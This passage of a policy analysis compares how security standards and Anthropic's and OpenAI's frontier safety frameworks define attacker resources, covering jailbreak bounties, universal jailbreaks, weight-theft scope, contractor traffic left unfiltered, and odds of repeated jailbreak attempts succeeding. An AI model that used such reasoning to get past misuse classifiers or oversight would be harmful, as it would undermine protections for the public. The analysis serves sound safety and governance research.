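| II | Build tools for publicly known flaws | A phishing email that imitates a known contact |
| III | Discover new flaws and steal data to sell | |
| IV | Do so in organised, well-funded teams, criminal or state | The Flame virus |
| V | Plant flaws in products during design, manufacture or delivery | Altered hardware inside a target's systems |
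| VI | Combine hacking with a state's full military and intelligence powers, in many operations at once | Altered hardware, with help from spies or physical access |

The board gave each tier a dollar figure for the nominal investment needed to participate at that level. Attackers in Tiers III and IV are better funded than those below, and those in Tiers V and VI can invest billions of dollars and years of work. At the low end, the board quoted $40 to $4,000 for toolkits that let almost anyone exploit a known flaw that the victim hasn't fixed.

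An entry price is the cost of reaching a tier, whereas RAND's budgets cap spending on a single operation. The board distinguishes Tier VI from Tier V largely by whether an attacker has the money, people and equipment to run many operations at once.

The board's best-documented case of a top-tier attack is a Soviet operation in which 16 electric typewriters with hidden transmitters reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. The typewriters sent nearly every keystroke to a listening post. Even after an allied service tipped off the Americans, about 25 engineers had to work six days a week with X-ray equipment to find the device, and the whole effort took several months.

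But capable attackers rarely start with such methods. They use the simplest technique that will work, partly to hide among ordinary criminals. The department's own red teams always got into its networks with Tier I and II methods. A crude attack is therefore weak evidence that the attacker has few resources, and a defender worried about state attackers has to test against simple attacks as well as advanced ones.

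The board also matched each pair of tiers to a response. Good defences can stop attackers in Tiers I and II. The department also needs plans to limit the damage from attackers in Tiers III and IV. The board considered full defence against Tiers V and VI impossible and recommended deterrence, including the threat of retaliation.

### What a capability threshold could borrow

The three schemes make different parts of the resource assumption explicit.

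| | Common Criteria | IEC 62443 | Defense Science Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the grade | One attack on one product | The protection of one part of a plant | The attacker |
| Time | Days to months | Not stated | Years, for the top tiers |
| Money | Only through equipment | "Low" to "high" | Nominal investment for each tier |
| Skill | Four grades | Generic or specific to industrial control | Ability to use, find or create flaws |
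| Access to the target | Days of access and number of samples | Not stated | From the internet up to the supply chain and spies |

None of the three standards sets rules for AI models, so applying them to capability thresholds is an extrapolation. The Common Criteria score looks the most useful, because testers could score the same attack with and without a model. If an AI model cut the drive attack from seven weeks to five days, the model would count as part of the equipment. It arguably fits the manual's description of bespoke equipment, whose distribution is controlled, if the developer restricts it to a few organisations. If anyone can use it, it is standard equipment, and the power-analysis tools determine the equipment score.

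| Situation | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 18 | Moderate |
| Restricted model | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 | Moderate |
| Public model | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 12 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Public model that also replaces the expert | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | Basic |

In this example, the release moves the attack down a band even though the model's capabilities don't change. A developer could set its threshold at a drop like this, such as from Moderate to Basic for a named class of attacks. Outsiders could then check the developer's rating factor by factor, which they can't do with a threshold of "meaningful uplift". The points would still be conventions, and a fall of six points wouldn't correspond to any particular rise in the chance of an attack.

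Developers could also specify individual factors instead of a total. Common Criteria lets a product's author do this, for example by specifying attackers who are experts with specialised equipment. A biological threshold could similarly specify a trained virologist with six months and a standard laboratory. Developers could also choose an attacker for each part of the system, as in IEC 62443, so that a framework assumes one attacker for cyberattacks and another for biology. Following the smartcard method, they could report the effort needed to discover an attack separately from the effort needed to repeat it, since one person may take months to find a jailbreak that thousands then copy in minutes.

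The main gap in these standards is how they grade computing power. Common Criteria counts hundreds of PCs linked over the internet as specialised equipment, worth 4 points, and has only two higher grades. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, raising the budget from $500 to $5,000 lifted the chance of success from 18% to 87%, but these coarse grades would probably miss the difference. Elapsed time has a similar problem. A thousand copies of a model that finish in one day score 0 for time, even if they do years of work between them. An AI version of the scale would need a separate factor for inference compute, measured in dollars or tokens.

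It would also have to account for chance. The basic Common Criteria model ignores whether an attack relies on unlikely chance events, although testers may cite that reliance to justify a different rating. The pass-number example suggests including chance by converting the average number of attempts into time. An attack that works 2% of the time takes 50 independent attempts on average. If a provider allows ten attempts a day, those take five days, which scores 1 point. A limit of one a day raises that to 50 days and 7 points. An attacker with ten accounts could still make ten attempts a day under the lower limit, so the score also depends on how well the provider can link accounts belonging to the same person.

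## How Anthropic describes the attacker

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since publishing it in September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and appears to still be current in December. Anthropic has changed its description of the attacker several times and often explains why in its changelogs.

Until 2026 Anthropic built the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards. ASL-2 was the baseline, and a model that crossed certain capability thresholds needed ASL-3, which has one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing theft of the weights. Anthropic first released a model under ASL-3 in May 2025.

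### From a share of compute to a "realistic attacker"

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer between the model and the threshold. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced both numbers with a general requirement that testers match the effort expected of potential adversaries. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of testing could not yet support a precise buffer.

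Anthropic had also struggled to follow its own rules. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits that some tests lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts). It judged that the tests were unlikely to have missed much, but testing without repeated attempts comes close to assuming that an attacker will try only once.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains the fullest statement of the newer approach. Testers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model even with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers". This involved several steps:

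1. Assume that jailbreaks and theft are possible, and so test the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities.
2. Consider the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.
3. At a minimum, fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less.
4. Forecast informally whether more training or better elicitation would improve the results before the next round of tests.

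A footnote comes closest to specifying the attacker's resources. The model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques, which Anthropic defined as those available to a moderately resourced group. Such a group doesn't build large amounts of custom infrastructure or use confidential information. Testers also had to leave some headroom in case somebody fine-tuned or stole the model in the following months.

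The old 1% rule was arbitrary, since an attacker's budget has no fixed relation to a developer's, but an auditor with access to the accounts could have checked whether the developer followed it. The newer rule is rightly based on what a realistic attacker would spend, but it doesn't measure that amount. One team could spend $5,000 on elicitation and another $500,000, and both could say they had matched a realistic attacker.

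### Two weapons thresholds with different attackers

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lower one, CBRN-3, concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. An appendix assumed these attackers had funding, up to one year and no specialised expertise at the start. Testers were to compare what such attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with only the online resources of 2023. These resource assumptions are unusually complete, although the appendix did not specify the amount of funding. Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

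The higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerned state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams. Anthropic defined it as the ability to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this pair with thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) kept the wording of the novel-weapons threshold, but version 3.3 rewrote it in May 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the rewritten text.

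| | CBRN-4 in version 2.2 | Novel weapons in 3.0 and 3.1 | Novel weapons in 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Threat actors such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes |
| What the model must do | Substantially improve the programme's ability to develop weapons | Significantly help the team make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
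| Potential harm | No minimum stated | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | The world of 2023 | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

In the current wording, the resource the attacker lacks is expertise. The team has money and trained biologists, but only a small number of people in the world (Anthropic suggests hundreds) could take the team from designing a new agent to deploying it. Presumably most of them would refuse, and approaching one might alert the authorities. A model that does the specialist's job gives the team expertise it may not be able to buy.

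Anthropic said it made the change to better track the threat it was concerned about. The revision makes the threshold easier to cross in one respect and harder in another. Suppose one model lets a team of recent PhDs, with no specialist, make a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19. It would cross the current threshold but not the old one, which required far greater harm. Suppose another model lets a team that already has its specialist make a weapon far worse than COVID-19 in one year instead of three. That is surely significant help, so this model would have crossed the old threshold, but it may not cross the current one because it doesn't replace anyone on the team.

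Anthropic put no figure on "moderately resourced", so the change to "well-resourced" may not mean a larger budget. A budget of "millions" falls between RAND's limits of $1 million for OC3 and $10 million for OC4. The threshold still doesn't specify how long the team has, how much inference compute it can buy or whether it can fine-tune the model.

### How long a novice needs help

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These now contain much of the detail about attackers. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February and focuses on chemical and biological weapons because getting the materials is a bigger obstacle for radiological and nuclear ones.

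Anthropic assumes that a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works for only an afternoon should be much less useful to this attacker. Anthropic therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on any question in the field, and especially those that don't make the answers worse.

This makes persistence the novice's main resource. Anthropic had earlier forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for at most one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. An attacker who needed daily help would often be stuck, but a patient one could save up questions for the days when a jailbreak worked. By February, the record was better than the forecast. Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in at least the previous six months, although it had taken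 longer than it hoped to fix the ones it found privately. It also acknowledges that a novice might get a detailed plan in a single session and then carry it out alone, in which case it would have less confidence in its safeguards.

Anthropic exempts vetted customers from the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, so these customers don't need a jailbreak. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. An attacker could try to gain an exemption or steal an exempt customer's access key, which Anthropic considers unlikely but not implausible.

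A failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 gave contractors similar access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. A malicious contractor would probably have needed to bypass only the model's own refusals, and Anthropic notes that widely known jailbreaks defeat those in most of today's models. A safeguards test on the public product would not have covered this attacker, who would have needed very little skill or money.

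### Who might steal the weights

Version 2.2 lists the thieves that ASL-3 security should stop.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new attack methods or compromised insiders |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws |
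| Corporate spies | Insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights |
| Other employees | |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | |

Whether an attacker is in scope depends on how it attacks as well as its budget. The same state hacking unit is in scope when it sends mass phishing emails but out of scope when it studies Anthropic's network and designs an attack for it.

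Before version 2.2, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 amended a footnote to exclude every "sophisticated" insider, and defined sophistication by access instead of skill. ASL-3 therefore doesn't have to stop the employees best placed to steal the weights, including an engineer who has never hacked anything but can request an hour on a system that handles them.

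Anthropic gave two reasons. It expected weapons misuse at this level to involve many people using unguarded models, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It also thought the few employees capable of theft did not significantly affect the risk. The first reason is plausible as long as jailbreaks are easier than theft, but it weakens as the classifiers improve. The second depends on how trustworthy those employees are, which is hard for outsiders to judge. RAND, by contrast, expects a system at SL3 to resist such insiders.

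### The argument for leaving out the strongest thieves

Anthropic did not claim in version 2.2 that states were unlikely to attack it. It excluded them because further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The model has crossed the lower threshold, so it could help novices.
2. A follow-up test finds that it is well short of the higher one, so it would do little for a state programme with its own experts.
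3. A state that stole the weights would therefore gain little.
4. The company can reasonably leave the very expensive defences against states until a later model needs them.

The argument is sensible but incomplete. A state with a working weapons laboratory has little use for a tutor that brings science graduates up to its level, and measures such as isolated networks slow down research. But the argument can fail even if the follow-up test is accurate.

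Whoever steals the weights may not be the one who uses them. A state could leak them, lose them to another thief or give them to a group it sponsors, and the novices described in the lower threshold would then have a model without safeguards. Anthropic considers a version of this in the February *Risk Report*, where someone steals the weights and makes an unguarded model widely available. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, partly because the theft is difficult and partly because it would expect to notice and shut the model down. However, the difficulty of theft is a weak reason when the thief is a state, since the security standard doesn't aim to stop states.

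A stolen model may also be useful for something the test didn't cover. Version 2.2 had thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but it listed cyberattacks only among the abilities that needed more study. A model could test below both thresholds and still help an intelligence service do more harm.

The follow-up test may assume too weak an attacker. It used the same procedures as the original test, which were limited to techniques available to a moderately resourced group. The excluded states have far more resources, can build the custom infrastructure that the definition of "widely accessible" rules out, and may have confidential data on weapons. A finding that a moderately resourced group couldn't draw a dangerous ability out of the model is therefore weak evidence about what a leading state could do.

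Anthropic removed some dangerous material from the training data. The February *Risk Report* says that this lowered the model's measured abilities somewhat, and that a sophisticated actor with the weights could plausibly undo the removal by fine-tuning. None of the tests it lists for novel weapons includes an attempt to do this.

Anthropic has since changed its reason for the exclusion. In 2025 it argued that it didn't need to stop these attackers. The February 2026 *Risk Report* keeps essentially the same three groups out of scope, but there Anthropic explains that defending against sophisticated insiders and states requires security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The two reasons could both be true, since Anthropic still judged in February that its best model gave well-resourced weapons programmes no uplift. But the second reason would still apply to a model that did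 give them uplift. Read literally, the report also applies the exclusions to misuse, whereas version 2.2 applied them only to theft.

The premise about capabilities may no longer hold. In August, according to the news feed of Webull, a trading platform, Anthropic said it was acting as though its models could significantly help relevant threat actors make, obtain or deploy chemical or biological weapons. That description could fit either threshold. Little has changed if Anthropic meant the lower one, since it already thought in February that its best models might have crossed it. If it meant the higher one, the second step in the original argument for ignoring state thieves no longer holds.

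### Why Anthropic points to SL4

In Version 2.2, Anthropic expected models at the higher weapons threshold to need "ASL-4" protection, but left the details of that protection for a later update. Version 3.4 refers to RAND's security scale instead. For novel weapons, it says a developer should argue that theft or misuse of its models won't make threat actors significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this would likely mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level designed to stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups.

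The thief and the weapons maker may be different people, a possibility the older scope argument neglected. This explains why the required security level seems high for a team of recent biology PhDs, who probably couldn't break into a data centre. Anthropic sets the level by the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Under the threshold for automated research, it adds that companies or states within such a regime need not treat each other as threats to their model weights. A treaty could therefore lower the security a model needs without any change to the model.

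Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry but says it can't commit to its recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. For novel weapons, it commits to applying safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse, and to identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon and sharing them with policymakers. These commitments fall well short of the SL4 recommendation, because ASL-3 excludes the state attackers that SL4 is meant to stop.

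The gap became more pressing in November 2026. Version 3.4 also recommends security near SL4 for automated research. A company crosses the automated research threshold if, for example, AI plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a November 10 filing that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Anthropic did not think that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold by itself, but called that assessment uncertain. Five days earlier, the nonprofit evaluator METR had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

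At this threshold Anthropic recommends considering attackers at the top of the scale, including users "backed by top-tier states" and malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. These attackers must not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This brings the insiders whom version 2.2 excluded back into scope. SL4 doesn't fully match this description, because RAND assigns the top-priority operations of the most capable states to OC5, which it pairs with SL5. The word "roughly" allows for security beyond SL4, but a company that aimed for SL4 would still be exposed to a top-tier state's highest-priority attacks.

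### What Anthropic spent on testing

The February *Risk Report* shows how much effort went into imitating these attackers. Many of its results come from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with each model.

| Exercise | Effort |
|---|---|
| Trial of planning to acquire a bioweapon | Two days per participant, using a model without safeguards |
| Expert red-teaming on known weapons | Three days, by biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte |
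| Expert red-teaming on novel weapons | Two days, by specialists in bioengineering or biosecurity |
| Automated virology tasks | Best of five attempts |
| Public search for jailbreaks | More than 100 active hackers a month; up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak |

Anthropic doesn't report the tokens or dollars spent on the capability tests in the first four rows, but the times are much shorter than those it assumes for an attacker. Two days is about half a percent of the year that version 2.2 allowed a novice. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to translate such results into how much Claude would help with a complex project lasting months, and that it is uncertain about the skills of real attackers. On the automated tasks, a model that succeeds 2% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts only about one time in ten.

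Anthropic ran the first two exercises for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It did not repeat them for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model in February, because it already applied ASL-3 to every model of similar or greater ability. It saves the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. This is a reasonable way to apply the lower threshold, but the trials therefore don't measure how much more a novice could do with the newer model.

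The bounty gives an amateur who finds a jailbreak a good reason to sell it to Anthropic for $45,000 instead of keeping it, and Anthropic watches black markets for signs that jailbreaks are worth more elsewhere. This offers less protection against the team in the novel-weapons threshold. With $2 million, that team could offer more than forty times the bounty, if it could find a seller willing to take the risk.

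Anthropic recognised that it might face attackers stronger than its bounty hunters. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. The company hoped this would help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored groups with large teams. It reported reaching the goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. Outperforming hundreds of volunteers is an improvement on relying on them, but it doesn't show how the system compares with a state's full-time team.

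### What version 3 no longer specifies

Version 3.4 omits several parts of the resource assumption that version 2.2 contained:

- the novice's funding, time limit of one year and 2023 baseline
- the rule that testers must extrapolate to realistic attackers, along with the definition of a moderately resourced group and the minimum amount of fine-tuning
- the list of thieves in and out of scope, which now appears in Risk Reports
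- any entry for cyberattacks

Some of this may continue in practice. For instance, Anthropic still tests models without safeguards, and a Risk Report must describe the threats it considers and the evidence from tests. But Anthropic can change its testing methods from one report to the next without amending the policy.

Anthropic's main explanation is that lists of required controls proved "overly rigid" for future models. It now prefers to set out what a developer should argue about its level of risk, and which actors the argument should address. This approach has produced a better description of the team behind a novel weapon than any earlier version of the framework had. It less clearly justifies dropping the novice's year or the 2023 baseline, which were assumptions about the attacker and not controls. Anthropic warns that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment,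 and suggests that third parties should eventually judge such arguments.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already criticized the ASL-3 misuse standard in the more detailed policy for not identifying its "realistic" threat actors. In a footnote to that standard, Anthropic explained that it had deliberately left out the number of hours, the level of access and the pass mark for red-teaming. It wanted to set the pass mark in light of other factors, such as how quickly it could respond to jailbreaks.

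Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the assumption about skill in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying too much on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people supposedly can't learn from text. They cite, among other examples, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success is evidence against treating a lack of laboratory training as a firm barrier, though one case in chemistry doesn't establish how often novices would succeed in biology. Anthropic takes no firm side, noting in February that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.

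Evidence about real attackers is only beginning to accumulate. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. Only one case involved its most capable model classes. Such cases can show that an assumed attacker exists, but they can't establish an upper limit on attackers' resources, because the best-resourced attackers are probably the hardest to catch.

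## How OpenAI describes the attacker

OpenAI specifies an attacker for biological and chemical weapons but not for cyberattacks. This mattered in August 2026, when the company had to decide whether a new model, Astra, had reached its highest cyber threshold. The thresholds come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy from December 2023.

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

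| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model must do | Resources or baseline stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Novices | Enable them to create known threats | Unlimited access to 2021 tools, for comparison |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new one without human help | Tools and equipment, for the second route |
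| Cybersecurity, High | Not stated | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks | None |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Not stated | Attack well-defended systems in new ways without human help | Unspecified tools |
| AI self-improvement, High | OpenAI's researchers | Match a mid-career engineering assistant for each of them | The researchers' 2024 baseline |
| AI self-improvement, Critical | Not stated | Fully automate AI research | The pace of progress in 2024 |

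OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds don't involve an attacker. At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls but no safeguards against misuse, so the outsider it has to guard against is someone trying to steal the model.

### A novice with the tools of 2021

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Its High biology threshold requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help beyond what novices could get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

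OpenAI's baseline predates ChatGPT, so help that any chatbot now provides still counts towards the threshold. "Unlimited access" makes the threshold harder to reach, because it strengthens the comparison group. OpenAI doesn't specify how long the novice works or how much money the novice has for a laboratory, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed its novice up to a year.

The fixed date prevents risk creep when OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous, but risk creep can return when the company chooses safeguards, because it also considers what other developers have released. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, the company acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's.

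A model can reach the Critical threshold in two ways. The first is to enable an expert to develop something comparable to the most dangerous known biological agents. OpenAI doesn't say whether the expert has colleagues, money or a well-equipped laboratory. The second is to operate equipment and complete the whole process by itself. The attacker then needs no skill, but somebody still has to pay for the automated laboratory.

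Neither threshold covers experts who want to make a known weapon. A model could save a trained team months of work on a known pathogen without enabling a novice to make that pathogen or an expert to invent a new one. OpenAI may assume that such a team would succeed anyway, but help that makes success faster or more likely could still matter.

OpenAI's routine tests measure the model's knowledge and don't track novices through a project. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of laboratory know-how, each with a pass mark based on expert performance. The pass mark for the 322 virology questions is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 56%, or 63% with refusals counted as correct. With refusals counted this way, it passed three of the four tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High, though it says laboratory studies with people could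 change this conclusion.

### The cyber thresholds and the "net new" test

A model reaches the High cyber threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The Critical threshold also has two routes:

- Without human intervention, the model finds flaws unknown to the vendor in many hardened critical systems in real use and turns them into working attacks, called zero-day exploits, including the most severe kinds.
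- Starting from only a broad goal, the model plans a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carries it out from start to finish.

"Without human intervention" implies that the attacker needs little expertise. But the definition sets no limit on cost, so a model that needs $5 million of computing power to break into each system would qualify, as would one that needs $50.

OpenAI does consider cost when deciding which capabilities to track. It tracks a category of capability only if the harmful outcome is "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with existing tools, such as those of 2021. Cybersecurity needs this qualification because states and criminals could already buy zero-day exploits. A model changes who can get them, how many they can get and how much they pay. OpenAI's explanation of the Critical threshold is consistent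 with this reading, since it warns of catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors". An assumption about cost thus helps to justify tracking cyber capabilities, but the thresholds don't include it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one "extremely high". It also points out that models might make human hackers far more effective before they automate the work. A model that let ten skilled people do the work of a hundred would be dangerous if a criminal gang used it, even if the gang still directed every attack. OpenAI's definition may cover this case, because it lists automation as one way of removing bottlenecks, but both of its examples involve automation.

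### How hard OpenAI's testers try

OpenAI wants its capability tests to approximate the "high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". In practice, testers should:

1. Use the model's most capable settings.
2. Use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may mean training a separate one.
3. Give the model the best scaffolding available at the time.
4. Match the access that attackers will probably have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

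"High end" rules out testing with a lazy or careless attacker. "Expected" limits the test to attackers that OpenAI's threat model anticipates, so the rule is imprecise without a description of those attackers, and the framework doesn't give one for cyberattacks.

OpenAI's rule on software is more demanding than Anthropic's 2025 rule, which covered only techniques available to a moderately resourced group. But OpenAI doesn't specify a number of attempts or a budget in tokens or dollars, and the limits it chose for Astra varied by benchmark. A benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine combined the results of five attempts, a reverse-engineering benchmark allowed four, and another cyber benchmark capped tokens but not time. These are reasonable ways to compare models, but the results don't show what an attacker could achieve with fifty attempts.

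The example about fine-tuning also leaves a gap. OpenAI expects customers of a closed model to have no access to its weights, so the rule doesn't clearly require testers to retrain the model for extra skill, though someone who stole the weights could. Removing the model's refusals imitates part of what a thief might do, but doesn't teach the model anything about biology or hacking.

OpenAI calls any one-time test a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolding and elicitation techniques keep improving. Deciding that a model is below a threshold therefore requires some margin for error. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account and reassesses its tests as needed, but its framework doesn't specify a margin. Anthropic's first policy, by contrast, had a sixfold buffer.

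In one test for the Critical biology threshold, Astra had to predict how well altered viral shells would assemble. It scored 0.528, below OpenAI's provisional mark of 0.600. It missed the marks in three newer tests by more, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical for biology. That conclusion is reasonable because Astra fell short on all four tests. But the first miss was small enough that, on its own, it would be hard to rule out that better tools could close the gap.

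### The attacker who can retrain gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI had to apply the fine-tuning rule to gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone could download and alter. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) assumes an attacker who can train models as well as OpenAI can. OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, using tasks with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises.

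The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold in both fields, and with open-weight models from other developers. The retrained gpt-oss performed worse than o3. It may have slightly increased open models' capabilities in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

This assumes a much stronger attacker than a novice with a chatbot, which suits a release that OpenAI can't reverse. Few attackers could match the company's training team, so that team's failure to reach High is fairly good evidence that attackers would fail too. The result is still a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, because they can keep the weights for years and use methods that didn't exist in 2025. The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly. Comparing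 gpt-oss with other open models could allow risk creep, because the baseline moves as new models are released.

### What breaking the safeguards costs

In an appendix to the framework, OpenAI suggests measuring red-teamers' "success per resources", both when they try to jailbreak a model and when they try to create many accounts without detection. This is useful because it treats safeguards as a way to increase the resources an attacker needs. But OpenAI presents the measure only as an illustration and doesn't specify how many resources an attacker should need. The commentary on the 2025 version likewise found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

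OpenAI applied part of this idea to Astra. In one jailbreak test, an automated attacker adapts its approach over several turns, and OpenAI measures how well the model resists jailbreaking as the number of attempts grows. The model passes only if every attempt fails. In a separate test with fixed prompts, Astra resisted 91.5% of the cyber jailbreaks. If an attacker tried ten, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one working would be about 59%. This estimate covers only the model, and an attacker would also have to get past OpenAI's filters without losing the account.

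One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours to run the model under attack alone. At a hypothetical $1.50 an hour, that would cost $300,000, which is thirty times the budget of a lone professional on RAND's scale but less than a third of a criminal syndicate's. The search also had advantages that outsiders lack, such as access to the model's private reasoning. It found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed, but OpenAI doesn't report how much computing power each discovery took.

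An attacker may gain more from taking over a vetted defender's account, which requires no skill at jailbreaking, than from a better jailbreak. Under normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. OpenAI includes stolen trusted identities in its threat model and requires individual members of the programme to use stronger account security. Vetted users still face some limits. On a broader test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% with Daybreak Blue.

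### Security controls with no named thief

The measures in the security appendix of OpenAI's framework are meant to protect models against "external and internal adversaries". They include encryption, strict access limits, outside audits and approval by several people for critical changes. The appendix also cites general security standards, including ISO 27001. But OpenAI doesn't name a RAND security level or say which kinds of thieves the measures should stop.

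OpenAI doesn't exclude any attackers, but it also doesn't commit to stopping any in particular. "External adversaries" could mean a hobbyist with $1,000 or an intelligence service with $1 billion, and a company could have all the listed measures and still be unable to stop the intelligence service. Anthropic's approach has the opposite weakness, since it lists the attackers in scope and openly excludes many insiders and targeted state operations.

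### Small organisations in the Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sorts capabilities into tiers. For biology, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, including the novice and the 2021 baseline. Tier 1, the lowest, includes models that provide "minor uplift" or lower barriers for experts, which confirms that OpenAI worries less about modest help for people who already have the skills.

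The main addition concerns cyberattacks, where Tier 2 reuses the High threshold but specifies that the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". OpenAI doesn't define "small" or state a budget. Three people with $50,000 would presumably qualify, and a gang of ten with $1 million might. The wording doesn't literally cover a lone hacker, even if AI agents let one person do a gang's work.

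The new wording could also change how a model is classified. A model useful only to an agency with hundreds of hackers and its own infrastructure might cross the High threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, which doesn't restrict who benefits, but not meet Tier 2.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* also sets a much lower harm threshold, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident instead of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. This makes poorer attackers more relevant, since a small group is more likely to be able to cause $1 billion in damage than $200 billion.

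OpenAI regards test results as a lower bound, so as a precaution it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

### The Astra decision

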